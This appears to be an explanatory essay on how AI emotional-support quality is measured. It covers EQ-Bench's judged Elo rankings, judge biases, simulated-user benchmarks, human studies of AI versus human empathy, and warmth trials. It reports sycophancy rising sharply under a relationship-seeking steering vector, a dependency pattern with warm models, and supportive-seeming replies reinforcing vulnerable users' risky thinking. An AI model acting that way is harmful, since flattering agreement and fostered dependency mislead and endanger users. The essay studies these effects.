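The third version, EQ-Bench 3, dates from 2025 and has no answer key. It has 45 scenarios, according to *EQ-Bench*, a page on the benchmark-results site LLM Stats. In most of them, the tested model responds to three prewritten messages. The subjects include parenting, conflict between partners and tension at work. In an invented example, a friend writes that her sister has ignored her since a wedding, and asks for help with an angry letter. The model first describes what it and the friend are thinking and feeling, then writes its reply. At the end, it comments on its own performance. In other tasks, it analyses a transcript of people talking.

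A judge model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet by default, then marks the result. In the cheaper method, the judge uses a rubric to score each transcript from 0 to 20 on several criteria, and the software converts the result to a scale of 0 to 100. The leaderboard instead uses pairwise comparison, in which the judge reads two models' transcripts for the same scenario and decides which is better, and by how much, on eight criteria. These include demonstrated empathy, depth of insight, and whether the reply validates or challenges the person as the scene requires. The judge also rates each model's warmth, but this does not affect the ranking.

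The software turns the verdicts into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected share of comparisons that A wins is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

The documentation of EQ-Bench contains a sample result in which Mistral Medium 3 has a rating of 1273 and Mistral Large 1127. The gap is 146 points, so the formula gives

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−146/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.43) ≈ 0.70

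and we would expect Medium to win about 70% of the time. In the classic system, each result then changes the rating:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If K is 32, a win adds 32 × 0.30, or about 10 points, and a loss takes away 32 × 0.70, or about 22. EQ-Bench 3 estimates all the ratings together instead of one match at a time, and it also takes the margin of each win into account. The classic formula is still a fair guide to what a gap means.

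LLM Stats ranks Grok 4.1 Thinking first with 1586 points and the ordinary Grok 4.1 second with 1585. By the formula, a one-point gap means the leader would win 50.1% of comparisons, which is practically a tie. The list contains only these two models, both of which xAI released in November 2025, so it does not show which models lead in late 2026.

Elo ratings also only compare models with each other, so they could all stay the same even if every model became much better at comforting people. Because the designers wrote most of the user's messages in advance, the friend in the example would send the same second message whether the first reply soothed or insulted her.

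According to its documentation, the ranking measures how well a model handles social and emotional scenarios "under a consistent LLM judge". The documentation lists the reliance on a single judge as a limitation. The value of the ranking therefore depends largely on how good that judge is.

### Known biases of model judges

Model judges tend to prefer longer replies, as human raters often do. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues divide a reply's win rate into a part that reflects qualities independent of length, such as correctness and consistency, and a part that reflects the amount of information, which usually grows with length. To limit length bias, EQ-Bench 3 shortens transcripts before comparing them, though it usually scores full transcripts against the rubric.

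Judges may also favour their own writing. This is hard to establish, because a strong model's replies may merit the high marks it gives them. *Play Favorites* (2025) used expert human annotations as an independent measure of quality. With more than 5,000 replies and nine model judges, the study found that some judges, including GPT-4o, favoured their own replies. In the sample result in the EQ-Bench documentation, Mistral Medium 3 is both the judge and the winner, so the result alone can't show whether it was the better of the two models or favoured its own replies.

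The order in which a judge reads two replies can change its verdict. RP-Bench, a small community project on role-play quality, ran 168 comparisons in both orders, and the judge changed its verdict in 64% of them. Random verdicts would have changed in about half. The project also collected 2,013 votes from 338 people, and the model judges' rankings had a slightly negative correlation with the voters' rankings (−0.07 to −0.31). The exact figures may not apply to emotional support, because people who enjoy role-play want different things from people who are grieving. But order effects are easy to test for, and a benchmark that shows each pair in only one order has no protection against them.

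### Simulated users with an emotion score

In *Sentient Agent as a Judge*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) at Tencent replaced the fixed messages with a simulated user that reacts to each reply. The "sentient agent" is an ordinary language model, by default DeepSeek-V3, playing a character. They gave each character a personality, a troubling event, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. A character might ask for advice but really want someone to listen. For each scene, a model also wrote rules in advance for how the character would react to different kinds of reply.

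After every reply, the agent works out how the character would feel and updates an emotion score. In the paper's notation, slightly simplified, this is

(e_t, h_t) = f(S, c_{t−1}, e_{t−1})

Here e_t is the emotion score at turn t, and h_t is a written account of the character's thoughts. S is the character, c_{t−1} is the conversation so far, and e_{t−1} is the previous emotion score. The function f is a series of questions that the model answers about the character. The agent then writes the character's next message to fit the new mood.

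Suppose a character who has missed a promotion starts with an emotion score of 50 and secretly wants to complain. If the tested model offers a five-step career plan, the score might fall to 40. If it then asks what hurt most, the score might rise to 52. (These scores are invented.) The model's mark is the final emotion score, averaged over 100 scenarios.

In the May 2025 ranking, the then-latest version of GPT-4o came first with 79.9 points. It brought the character to the top of the scale in 51 conversations and left the character below 10 in only four. The August 2024 version scored 31.8. Length does not explain the ranking, since the top model used about 3,300 tokens (word fragments) per conversation, while OpenAI's o3 used 13,300 and scored 62.7. These models are now old, so the ranking does not show which models lead today.

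The paper's main evidence that the emotion scores are valid is partly circular. The scores had a correlation of 0.82 with ratings on the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, an established questionnaire about helping relationships. DeepSeek-V3, rather than a human client, filled in the questionnaire after reading the simulated user's thoughts, and it was usually playing that user as well. The same model also rated the quality of the dialogues, where the correlation was 0.79. These results show that the model's outputs are consistent with each other, but not that a person would have felt the same way.

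A check with human annotators is more informative. Four people predicted whether the user's mood should rise or fall at 100 points in the conversations. On average, they agreed with the simulation 85% of the time and with one another 79% of the time. The simulated user's reactions are therefore about as plausible as those an outside reader would expect. However, these are still third-party judgements about a simulated user.

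Zhang and colleagues also note that their ranking differs from that of Arena, a leaderboard based on public votes. GPT-4.1 was second on their ranking and ninth on Arena. They think this suggests their benchmark measures social understanding that Arena misses. They may be right, because Arena covers all kinds of tasks, but the two rankings would also differ if one of them were wrong.

The choice of simulated users also affects the scores. *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (2026) replaced a fairly uniform set of simulated help-seekers with a more varied one, and the support models scored lower on all five skills. To check that the model judge was not just reacting to difficult users, two graduate students in clinical psychology rated 60 of the dialogues. Their ratings were also lower for the varied set, and on four of the five skills the drop was larger than in the model judge's scores.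 *EmoHarbor* (2026), which uses 100 user profiles, reports that 20 models showed solid general empathy but often failed to fit their support to each user.

### When more empathy is not better

*MATE* (Hong, Choi and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem of fit with real people. In the first study, 29 young Korean adults and GPT-4o took turns answering 33 personal questions, which became more intimate over three stages of about 15 minutes each. After each stage, participants rated how close they felt to the model, and the researchers interviewed them at the end. Feelings of closeness grew, but many participants found the model's sympathy hollow. One said it picked keywords from their answers and returned "generic, surface-level empathy statements". Each reply contained the usual signs of empathy, and participants noticed the problem only when the model kept repeating the same kind of validation.

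In a second study with 53 other participants, the model criticised and rewrote each reply before sending it. Its instructions were to sound more natural and to offer empathy only when the user's concern suited the personality it was playing. After the first stage, these participants felt closer to the model than those in the first study (2.87 compared with 2.26 on a seven-point scale), but by the third stage the difference was no longer statistically significant.

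In interviews, participants now complained that the model was too positive and agreeable, which may explain the result. Among those whose model had a personality similar to their own, 10 of 16 made this complaint, compared with 1 of 13 in the first study. One participant called the model "almost too inhumanly positive". The rewriting would have looked like a clear success if the researchers had stopped after the first stage.

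Hong and colleagues also applied an established automatic measure of empathy to individual replies. It did not distinguish the conversations of 20 participants who had found the empathy hollow or excessive from those of nine who had found it fitting, but with such small groups, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference. The team did not randomly assign people to the two studies, and the rewriting instructions changed several things at once, so the results can't show which change made the model seem insincere. They do show that a reply with more signs of empathy can please the recipient less.

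A supportive reply can carry a more serious risk for vulnerable users. The University of Oxford describes SIM-VAIL, a test that simulates people with conditions such as depression, mania or psychosis, some of whom want the chatbot to endorse a risky plan. Across 810 conversations with nine models, risk often grew gradually as apparently supportive replies reinforced the thinking behind the user's condition. Newer models did considerably better. SIM-VAIL's automatic scores agreed substantially with clinicians' scores of the same conversations. Because the simulated users are deliberately difficult, the results do not show how often this risk arises in ordinary use.

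### How far the checks reach

*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these benchmarks to real users' own preferences. It uses 200 conversations between 11 American adults and eight unnamed models. After each conversation, the participants went through it turn by turn and recorded their emotions, what the model had done and what they would have liked it to do. They also wrote their own ideal version of each reply and compared it with the original and with a revision by the model. The benchmark tests how well 11 newer or rival models predict these judgements.

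The task proved hard. When shown two of the replies, Claude Opus 4.7 picked the one the participant preferred 64.6% of the time, the best result of the 11 models, where guessing would give 50%. Five models' rankings of the three replies tended to run against the participant's. Opus 4.7 was best at choosing between two replies but came last at answering yes-or-no questions about the behaviour participants would have preferred. On the overall score, which combines many such measures, all 11 models scored between 50.1 and 54.3 out of 100, with Claude Opus 4.6 first. These results date from May 2026.

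A model judge, Mistral Large, also scored the replies that the tested models wrote themselves. Its scores had a correlation of at most 0.25 with any measure based on participants' answers. The correlation may be weak partly because scores for single conversations are noisy, and writing a good reply is a different skill from predicting which reply someone will like. Still, the result gives little reason to substitute a judge's score for the recipient's opinion. The models were also worse at tracking the emotions of the five participants with a mental health diagnosis than those of the other six. The sample is very small, but people with a diagnosis are among those most likely to need support.

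Participants in AttuneBench rated their mood before and after each conversation. The benchmark uses these ratings to test whether a model can predict a participant's mood at the end of the conversation. It doesn't measure whether talking to the model improves mood, because the tested models never talked to the participants.

*CompanionBench* (August 2026), a test of AI companions, includes no comparison with human counsellors and leaves to future work whether its scores predict outcomes among actual users. *Position* (2026), which calls for models built around users' wellbeing, proposes voluntary follow-ups days or weeks after a conversation, using established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale.

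Because developers can also use a benchmark to train models, it matters whether researchers first check its scores against user outcomes. *CompanionBench* lists both training and this check among its future uses. *Position* proposes using follow-up results for evaluation first, and for training only after researchers have validated them. If developers train on a score before anyone has checked it against outcomes, their models will learn to produce responses the judge rates highly, whether or not users benefit.

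## From judging a reply to receiving one

Several teams have run experiments in which recipients rate the replies themselves. Recipients usually feel about as heard by an AI's reply as by a human stranger's, or more so, but how heard they feel depends a good deal on who they think wrote it.

### Separating the text from the label

In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked people recruited online to describe aloud a complex situation they were dealing with. One had just lost a job, and another was wondering whether to send her son to live with his father. Each person then received a written reply from either Microsoft's Bing Chat or another participant whom the researchers had asked to make the person feel understood. The researchers kept the AI replies about as long as a typical human reply. They varied the label on each reply separately from its true author, as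 Ruben and colleagues later did.

The data are public, and a Korean statistics course, *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, has rerun the analysis with 455 recipients. Recipients of AI-written replies averaged 5.74 out of 7 for feeling heard, compared with 5.17 for human-written replies. The label had a slightly larger effect. Recipients averaged 5.81 if they believed a person had replied and 5.13 if they believed Bing Chat had (SMD 0.49). The table gives both effects in points for all four ratings, with their sum in the last column.

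| Rating | AI-written minus human-written | Labelled AI minus labelled human | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling heard | +0.57 | −0.68 | −0.11 |
| Accuracy of the reply | +0.69 | −0.32 | +0.37 |
| The responder understood me | +0.72 | −0.70 | +0.02 |
| Connection to the responder | +0.64 | −0.93 | −0.29 |

The sum is useful because people who use a chatbot normally know that it is one. For them, the relevant comparison is between an AI reply labelled as AI and a human reply labelled as human, which differ in both text and label. Adding the two effects is reasonable because there was no interaction in the analysis, meaning that the AI label lowered the scores of both kinds of text by about the same amount. With correct labels, recipients would therefore find the AI's reply more accurate and feel about equally heard, but feel less connected to its author. Ovsyannikova and colleagues likewise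 say the study found no difference in feeling heard or understood when the labels were correct.

For the outside readers in the study by Ruben and colleagues, the text made far more difference than the label. The two studies may differ because people care more about who is answering when the problem is their own. But the human replies also differed, since Yin and colleagues asked their writers to make someone feel understood, while Ruben and colleagues reused physicians' short replies on Reddit, which were easier for an AI to beat.

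### The same reply from a person and from a machine

In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) report nine studies with 6,282 participants. An AI wrote every reply, and only the stated author changed. In the first study, participants described a recent emotional experience, then waited 60 seconds for a reply they believed either an AI or another participant was writing. Those who thought a person had answered rated the reply as more empathic (an SMD of 0.34) and scored higher on "positivity resonance", a sense of mutual warmth, uplift and trust (0.43). Across the studies, according to the preprint, replies attributed to a human also produced more positive and fewer negative emotions, so the label seems to affect how people feel as well as what they think of the writing.

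Zhao (2025) repeated the first study for a class project, using Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of GPT-4 (*Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*). Among her 272 participants, those who believed a person had written the replies rated them 9.15 out of 10, compared with 8.46 for those who believed an AI had written them. The SMD was 0.47, somewhat larger than in the original study, but with a sample this size the difference between the two estimates could easily be chance.

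People may also lower their ratings even if they only suspect that an AI helped. Rubin and colleagues found that the more participants believed an AI had contributed to a "human" reply, the less empathic and supportive they considered it. Zhao's result was in the same direction but too uncertain to confirm this. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people gave medical advice lower empathy ratings when the label named an AI instead of a human (a standardized mean difference of 0.27), and the reduction was almost the same when it named a human and an AI together (0.26). A doctor who openly uses AI to write warmer messages could lose some of the benefit.

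One explanation is that people credit a machine with understanding but not with feeling. Rubin and colleagues tested this by prompting the AI to emphasise one aspect of empathy at a time. According to *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, a summary from the Harvard Business School AI Institute (a co-author's institute), replies that emphasised understanding the person's emotions received almost the same ratings whether they were labelled as human or AI. A gap appeared when the replies emphasised sharing the person's feelings or caring about them. Zhao found a similar pattern, with a clear gap for sharing and caring and a smaller, uncertain one for understanding.

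A reply from a person, unlike one from a chatbot, shows the recipient that somebody spent time on their problem, so the label effect can be reasonable even though the words are identical. When Rubin and colleagues let participants choose between an immediate AI reply and a delayed human one, many waited for the human. Some waited even when a person would only read what they had written and not reply. These people partly valued having a human reader, which better wording from an AI would not provide.

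Knowing the source can even reverse which replies people rate as more empathic. *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which 84 trainee clinical psychologists read excerpts from therapy conversations. They rated the AI-generated excerpts as more empathic when they didn't know the source, but rated the human ones higher once the researchers revealed it. The trainees were judging other people's conversations and had an obvious professional interest in the result, so recipients might react less strongly to learning the source.

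### Choosing a human and rating the AI higher

Outside an experiment, people choose whom to turn to. Wenger and colleagues let participants make this choice in their four experiments. In the three with imagined situations, participants picked a card from one of two decks, truthfully labeled "HUMAN" and "AI", and rated the reply they had picked. In the fourth, participants described six situations from their own lives and chose a source for each. The researchers then obtained up to two replies per person, one from each source the person had chosen, and 140 people came back to read them.

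| Participants | Who wrote the human replies | Chose the human | AI's lead in feeling heard (seven-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 adults online | Five research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 (all ratings combined) |
| 196 students | The same assistants | 57.8% | 0.84 |
| 195 students | Selected amateurs and crisis responders | 62.1% | 0.21 |
| 148 adults online, with their own experiences | A different online participant for each person | 58.4% | 0.26 |

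People prefer to receive empathy from a human, but they rate the AI's replies higher when they choose them, which Wenger and colleagues call the "AI empathy choice paradox". The review *AI-Generated Empathy* also reports that people still prefer human empathy, even when they must wait for it.

The preference is consistent but mild. A rate of 57.8% means choosing the human about 12 times out of 20. If every student in the second experiment had picked the human deck with that probability on each turn, about 68% of them would have picked it more than ten times, and 69% did. So most students probably leaned slightly towards the human deck while trying both, rather than splitting into one group that wanted humans and another that wanted AI. The adults recruited online varied more, and about a quarter of them chose the AI most of the time.

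The AI's lead depended heavily on who wrote the human replies. It was more than 0.8 points against the five research assistants, who had each written 40 replies. It was only about a quarter of a point against writers selected for quality and against people who each wrote a single reply to a real person.

The evidence on emotion comes from three statements about whether reading the reply made participants feel comforted, cared for and validated. Wenger and colleagues average the responses into a score for feeling heard. The AI led on this score by almost exactly the same margin as on ratings of the text's empathy. This is some evidence that recipients who call a reply empathic also feel better for reading it, but the score does not measure a change in mood. Someone who has just agreed that a reply was caring may naturally agree that it made them feel cared for.

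Participants rated only replies from sources they had chosen, which complicates the comparison. Someone might ask the AI about a quarrel at work but turn to a human about the death of a parent, which is harder to respond to well. The analysis compared each participant's AI ratings with the same participant's human ratings, which removes differences between people but not between the occasions when they chose each source. Yin and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning replies at random, and they found a difference close to zero in their honest-label comparison. Their system, Bing Chat, was also older than the GPT-4o that Wenger and colleagues used, which is another plausible explanation for the difference between the two results.

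Perceived effort may be part of the appeal. Participants thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the humans had, though they may have answered as if the AI were a person rather than taking the question literally. They felt more heard when they perceived more effort. In the second experiment, each extra point of perceived effort went with a 1.09-point increase in feeling heard for human replies and a 0.72-point increase for AI replies. A visibly careful human reply may therefore be especially comforting, but an average stranger doesn't often write one. These findings are correlational because the researchers did not vary the effort.

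The paradox also looks less puzzling if people want more than one thing from a reply. The AI replies did not reliably outscore the high-quality human replies on authenticity or on connection to the responder, and Yin and colleagues found that labelling a reply as AI lowered ratings of connection the most. Someone who mainly wants contact with another person can sensibly choose the human even if they think the AI writes better.

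### Support after online abuse

*Empathy on Demand* (Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand, 2026), a study of verbal harassment, reports the largest advantage for AI in this group of experiments. Each of its 431 participants read one of six real online comments, which ranged from "You are a loser" to "You deserve to die", and imagined that a stranger had sent it to them. They then read three replies to their imagined request for support, one each from GPT-4o, a layperson and a mental health professional. The published procedure does not mention labelling the replies by author, so the scores probably reflect the text alone.

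On seven-point scales, participants gave GPT-4o's replies an average of 5.43 for feeling heard, compared with 4.15 for the professionals' and 4.39 for the laypeople's. The difference was larger for feeling able to cope, where GPT-4o's replies averaged 5.45, the professionals' 3.83 and the laypeople's 3.96. The differences remained when Bergner and colleagues adjusted for length, and the pattern was much the same among the 239 participants who had experienced online harassment before. That group is broader than it sounds, because the sample question covers comments that were "accusing, threatening, provocative, or rude". These participants were also still reacting to an imagined message.

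The coping score also needs careful interpretation, because participants rated statements such as "This response helps me to make a plan of action and follow it" without having to cope with anything themselves. The AI's replies contained far more material for a plan, which readers very probably noticed. In the larger collection from which Bergner and colleagues took the replies, four models suggested an average of 5.6 coping strategies per reply, compared with 1.3 for the human writers.

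Advice that lists more strategies is not necessarily better. About 65% of the models' suggestions involved engaging with the problem, such as confronting or reporting the harasser, while 56% of the professionals' suggestions involved keeping a distance, such as ignoring or blocking them. In one reply to a severe comment, GPT-4o suggested reporting and blocking the harasser, but it also drafted a message for the participant to send back, which ended by wishing the harasser "kindness and understanding". A professional might have good reason to advise against answering at all. Only a follow-up of people who had actually received such messages could show whose advice worked better.

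In Yin and colleagues' study, by contrast, Bing Chat gave more emotional support and less practical advice than the human writers, and recipients still felt more heard. Practical advice therefore can't fully explain AI's advantage, though it probably explains much of the difference in coping scores.

The study also provides an unusual check on model judges, because GPT-4o scored all 3,652 replies and participants rated 54 typical ones on similar qualities. For emotional validation, the models' replies led the professionals' by 3.48 points in GPT-4o's scores, while GPT-4o's replies led by 1.18 points in participants' ratings. For perspective taking, the leads were 3.22 and 0.72 points. Both sets of ratings favored the AI replies, but the leads were about three or four times as large in GPT-4o's scores. That ratio is only approximate because the sets of replies and the exact questions differed.

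### Live conversations

All the results so far concern a single written reply. In a live conversation, the recipient can answer, and the partner has to keep responding. In *The Illusion of Empathy*, Liu, Giorgi and colleagues (2024) analysed 155 text conversations in which online workers discussed a news article, 96 with a chatbot and 59 with another person. Participants rated whether their partner had "genuine empathy" on a scale from 1 to 7. Human partners averaged 5.42 and chatbots 4.04, the reverse of the usual result. Chatbots also scored lower on sharing the participant's emotions, relating to the situation in the article and seeing the participant's point of view, where the gap was smallest. Participants felt equally close to both kinds of partner.

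Even so, they rated the chatbots as better conversation partners. Only the later of the two datasets included this rating, and the analysis accounted for perceived empathy. Participants who saw little empathy in their partner still tended to rate the conversation well if they had talked to a chatbot, but not if they had talked to a person. Liu and colleagues suggest that people expect less empathy from a chatbot and so mind less when it is missing.

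The word "genuine" probably explains part of the reversal. Participants could admire a chatbot's sentences and still doubt that its empathy was real, especially as each of its messages began with "Bot:". But the label can't explain all of it, because GPT-4o also rated the chatbots as less empathic (4.10 compared with 4.98) when Liu and colleagues gave it the conversations without identifying the speakers. It may have recognised some of the chatbots from their style, as it identified participants correctly 61% of the time. The chatbots' instructions were also unusually restrictive, limiting them to two sentences at a time and forbidding them from asking how the person was feeling. This left little room for the paraphrasing and validation that usually earn models high scores.

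The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 and an early version of GPT-4, and nobody brought a personal problem to the conversation, so the result is weak evidence of how current models comfort people in distress. Newer live studies have mixed results. The chatbot in the University of British Columbia's texting trial expressed more empathy than the human partners, but many participants in Hong and colleagues' first study found GPT-4o's sympathy hollow.

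Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that complicates the account of labels. People who disclosed their feelings for 25 minutes benefited emotionally whether they believed their partner was an AI or a human. Perhaps much of the relief came from putting the problem into words. The experiments with single replies can't test this, because they compare one reply with another and have no group that wrote about a problem without receiving an answer.

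Ordinary users know they are talking to an AI, so the most relevant results are those in which replies were honestly labeled. In these, the gap between AI and human replies ranges from almost nothing for feeling heard in Yin and colleagues' data to about a quarter of a point in the AI's favor when Wenger and colleagues' participants used their own experiences. In both cases the human replies came from strangers, and a friend's reply might well have done better. Even recipients who believed that Bing Chat had answered them averaged 5.13 out of 7 for feeling heard, so the comfort itself is well supported. But they gave that score just after reading the reply, and such feelings can fade over a month of regular conversations.

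## Trials that compare warmer and cooler conversation partners

Four trials come close to testing directly whether a warmer reply leaves people better off later. In each, researchers varied how warm or supportive a conversation partner was and followed participants for two to six weeks. The trials range from 13 people to about 2,000, and "warmer" meant something different in each. Whether using a chatbot is better than not using one is a separate question. (In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), for example, chatbot users did not differ significantly overall from a control group in loneliness or social health.)

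### Setting a dose of warmth

In the largest trial, Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly a model acted as if it wanted a relationship with the user. At one extreme, the model joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have had personal experiences and revealed more about itself over the weeks. At the other, it was cold and formal.

The simplest way to produce such models is to give each one written instructions, but users can get a model to stop following them. When the team simulated requests such as "act more like a tool", the instructed models shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking. A trial is hard to interpret if participants can change their own treatment, so the team used a steering vector, which alters the model's internal calculations and which users can't remove by asking.

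A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is one more list of the same length, which the researchers add at a chosen layer:

new activations = original activations + λ × v

Here v is the vector and λ (lambda) is the dose. At λ = 1 the researchers add the full vector, at λ = −1 they subtract it, and at λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. To find v, the team collected about 16,000 training examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. They then trained v so that adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely. They used Llama-3.1-70B, which was much smaller than the leading models of the time, because the method needs access to a model's internals and Meta lets anyone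 download this model.

In a preliminary study with 297 people, the models' apparent relationship-seeking rose linearly with the dose, and their replies stayed coherent. However, the vector also increased sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whatever the facts. Scores on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. The main trial used a narrower range, from −1 to +1, but its warm models were probably also its most agreeable ones.

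Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1). They also randomised whether the person discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the model had access to earlier conversations. The main comparison is between everyone with a positive dose ("warm") and everyone with a negative dose ("cool"). The 1,506 people in the parallel study, who talked with a model only once, answered the health questionnaires about a month later.

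Relationship-seeking differs from empathy. A model can chat about its imaginary holidays while ignoring what the user has said, and a formal model can summarise a problem accurately and treat it as serious. Unlike the medical studies, this trial had no raters score the replies for empathy. But participants rated each week how well the AI understood them and how aware it was of their thoughts and feelings, and the warm models scored much higher. The trial therefore shows what happened to people who felt more understood because of how the model behaved.

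### Liking and wanting

The table gives the average difference between the warm and cool models. Ratings are on scales from 0 to 100, and the last two rows are in standard deviations.

| Measure | When participants answered | Warm minus cool (95% interval where reported) |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | After each conversation | +7.40 (5.35 to 9.45) |
| How likeable it was | After each conversation | +5.44 (3.42 to 7.46) |
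| How helpful it was | After each conversation | +0.22 (−1.85 to 2.29) |
| Pleasantness of mood | Before and after each personal conversation | +2.53 (1.37 to 3.69) |
| Feeling understood by the AI | Weekly | +10.34 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | Weekly | +6.04 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | Start and end of the month | +5.83 (3.20 to 8.46) |
| Emotional health | Start and end of the month | 0.00 SD (−0.05 to 0.05) |
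| Social health | Start and end of the month | 0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10) |

Kirk and colleagues interpret the ratings using a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually occur together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes he no longer much enjoys. The trial measured liking by how engaging and likeable the AI seemed. It measured wanting mainly by separation distress, the sadness participants felt when the week's conversations ended.

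In the first conversation, participants rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cool ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. The warm models' ratings fell by 0.17 points per session through habituation, the weakening of a response to something repeated. The cool models' ratings rose by 0.19 points per session, so people also grew to like the plainer manner. A developer who compared the models on first impressions would therefore overestimate the warm models' lasting advantage in engagement almost threefold. Helpfulness ratings hardly changed over the month, and the warm models never led on them.

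Even at the start, ratings peaked at a warmth dose of 0.5 and fell at 1. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 behaved like one at a dose of 0.28, and that models had become more relationship-seeking each year.

The sense of being understood also declined, by 1.70 points a week across all the models and somewhat faster for the warm ones. The extra loss was 0.50 points a week for each unit of dose, and the warm and cool groups were 1.5 units apart on average, so the warm group's lead of about 10 points shrank by less than a point a week. By this rough calculation, the lead was still about 9 points in the last week.

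Separation distress rose instead, by 1.92 points a week overall and slightly faster with the warm models. Kirk and colleagues see this as evidence that wanting had become decoupled from liking. The rise is suggestive, but most of it came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the AI for good. At the end of week two, participants answering the same question knew that the conversations would resume on Monday.

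The team also used a test that did not rely on what people said about their feelings. At the end, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and offered them the choice of saying goodbye to the AI or finishing at once. Pay was fixed, so a goodbye cost unpaid time. In all, 44% said goodbye, and the odds were about twice as high as in the single-conversation study. The warm models did not get significantly more goodbyes than the cool ones on average, partly because people also said goodbye fairly often to the coldest model. (Some regretted it. About 16% of them felt more negative towards the AI afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other models.)

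Averages can hide people who respond unusually, so Kirk and colleagues drew two trend lines for each participant, one for liking the AI and one for wanting it. Both rose for 45% of participants, both fell for 18%, and liking rose while wanting fell for 14%. The remaining 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the paper calls a dependency profile. The warm models increased the share with this profile by about 4 percentage points. The share was about 9 points higher among participants who discussed personal matters with a warm model than among those who discussed policy with a cool one.

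"Dependency" is a strong word for this pattern. The classification is based only on the direction of each line, not its steepness, so it includes a person whose enthusiasm fell slightly and who was a bit sad when the study ended. The random assignment supports the claim that warmth made the pattern more common. Whether the pattern is harmful depends on what happened to people's health.

### Health after a month

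On average, the model's warmth had no detectable effect on users' wellbeing. The difference in emotional health was 0.00 SD, and the interval rules out an average effect larger than 0.05 SD in either direction. If PHQ-9 scores have an SD of 5 points, 0.05 SD is a quarter of a point on a 27-point scale. The difference in social health was also close to zero.

This is the most informative published result on whether ratings predict outcomes among AI models. Users' own ratings of how well they felt understood differed by 10 points across the models, and the difference persisted for a month. Yet it was almost no help in predicting who would be less depressed or lonely at the end.

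The comparison pools two groups, people who discussed their lives and people who discussed policy. Warmth may only matter for the first group, so pooling could have hidden a small benefit. If a warm model improved emotional health by 0.10 SD in personal conversations and had no effect in political ones, the pooled effect would be 0.05 SD, which is just inside the interval. A benefit of 0.2 SD in personal conversations would be hard to reconcile with the data unless warmth did harm in political ones. The participants were also members of the general public, so the results may not apply to people who are severely lonely or to models designed for therapy.

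The choice of topic had a slightly larger effect than the model's warmth. Unexpectedly, people who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 SD (0.01 to 0.11), even though personal conversations had received higher ratings after the first session, by 3.9 points for likeability and 2.6 points for engagingness.

The parallel study helps show whether personal conversations did harm. Compared with people who had talked to the AI only once, those who spent the month discussing policy with it had better emotional health by 0.09 SD, while those who discussed personal matters were about the same (0.01 SD). This suggests that the personal conversations had little effect and the policy ones helped slightly, which Kirk and colleagues call an opportunity cost rather than direct harm. However, the comparison between the two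 studies is not randomised, and all these differences are tiny. The finding is stronger evidence that personal conversations don't help than that policy conversations do.

### A supportive chatbot and an ordinary student

In the texting trial at the University of British Columbia, the chatbot was more empathic than the human partners. The researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text a chatbot called Sam, text another first-semester student, or write one sentence a day about their day. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the trial, told Stephanie Hepburn in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?* that Sam was something like a perfect roommate. Its instructions drew on research into supportive friendships. Sam asked follow-up questions, validated feelings, responded warmly to good news, used emojis and remembered what each student had said days before. The human partners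 had no training.

Students filled in the UCLA Loneliness Scale before the trial and again on day 15. According to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted another student, and by about 2% in both the group that texted Sam and the group that kept the journal. A student who began with 40 points on the 20-to-80 version of the scale would drop to about 36 after texting a peer and to about 39 after texting Sam. The amount of contact can't explain the difference, because students in both texting groups sent about eight to ten messages a day.

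UBC reports that students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after journaling. But only those who texted a peer reported a more positive mood overall and feeling less isolated. Li compared the chatbot to a painkiller, which relieves a symptom for a while. A researcher who measured only negative mood after each chat would have concluded that Sam worked.

The team had a GPT model rate the empathy and engagement in about 2,000 daily conversations, and Sam scored substantially higher than the human partners on both. Sam ran on GPT-4o mini, so the judge was rating a related model. In Bergner's study of online abuse, GPT-4o gave AI replies a lead three or four times as large as human participants did. The size of Sam's lead is therefore doubtful, but it is much less doubtful that Sam was more empathic, since it had instructions to validate every feeling while the students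 were simply chatting.

The same ratings showed that students expressed less empathy to Sam than other students did to their human partners. A judge's preference for AI writing is unlikely to explain this result, because students wrote both sets of messages. Peers supported each other, while students who talked to Sam mostly received support. Li thinks this may be why only the peers helped, but the trial did not test this idea by varying how much support students gave.

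After two weeks, the researchers left the chat rooms open for another week. About 33% of students with a human partner continued, compared with 14% of those with Sam and 3% of those with a journal. A third of the human pairs also exchanged contact details. These numbers are a useful check on the loneliness scores because they record what students did without being asked.

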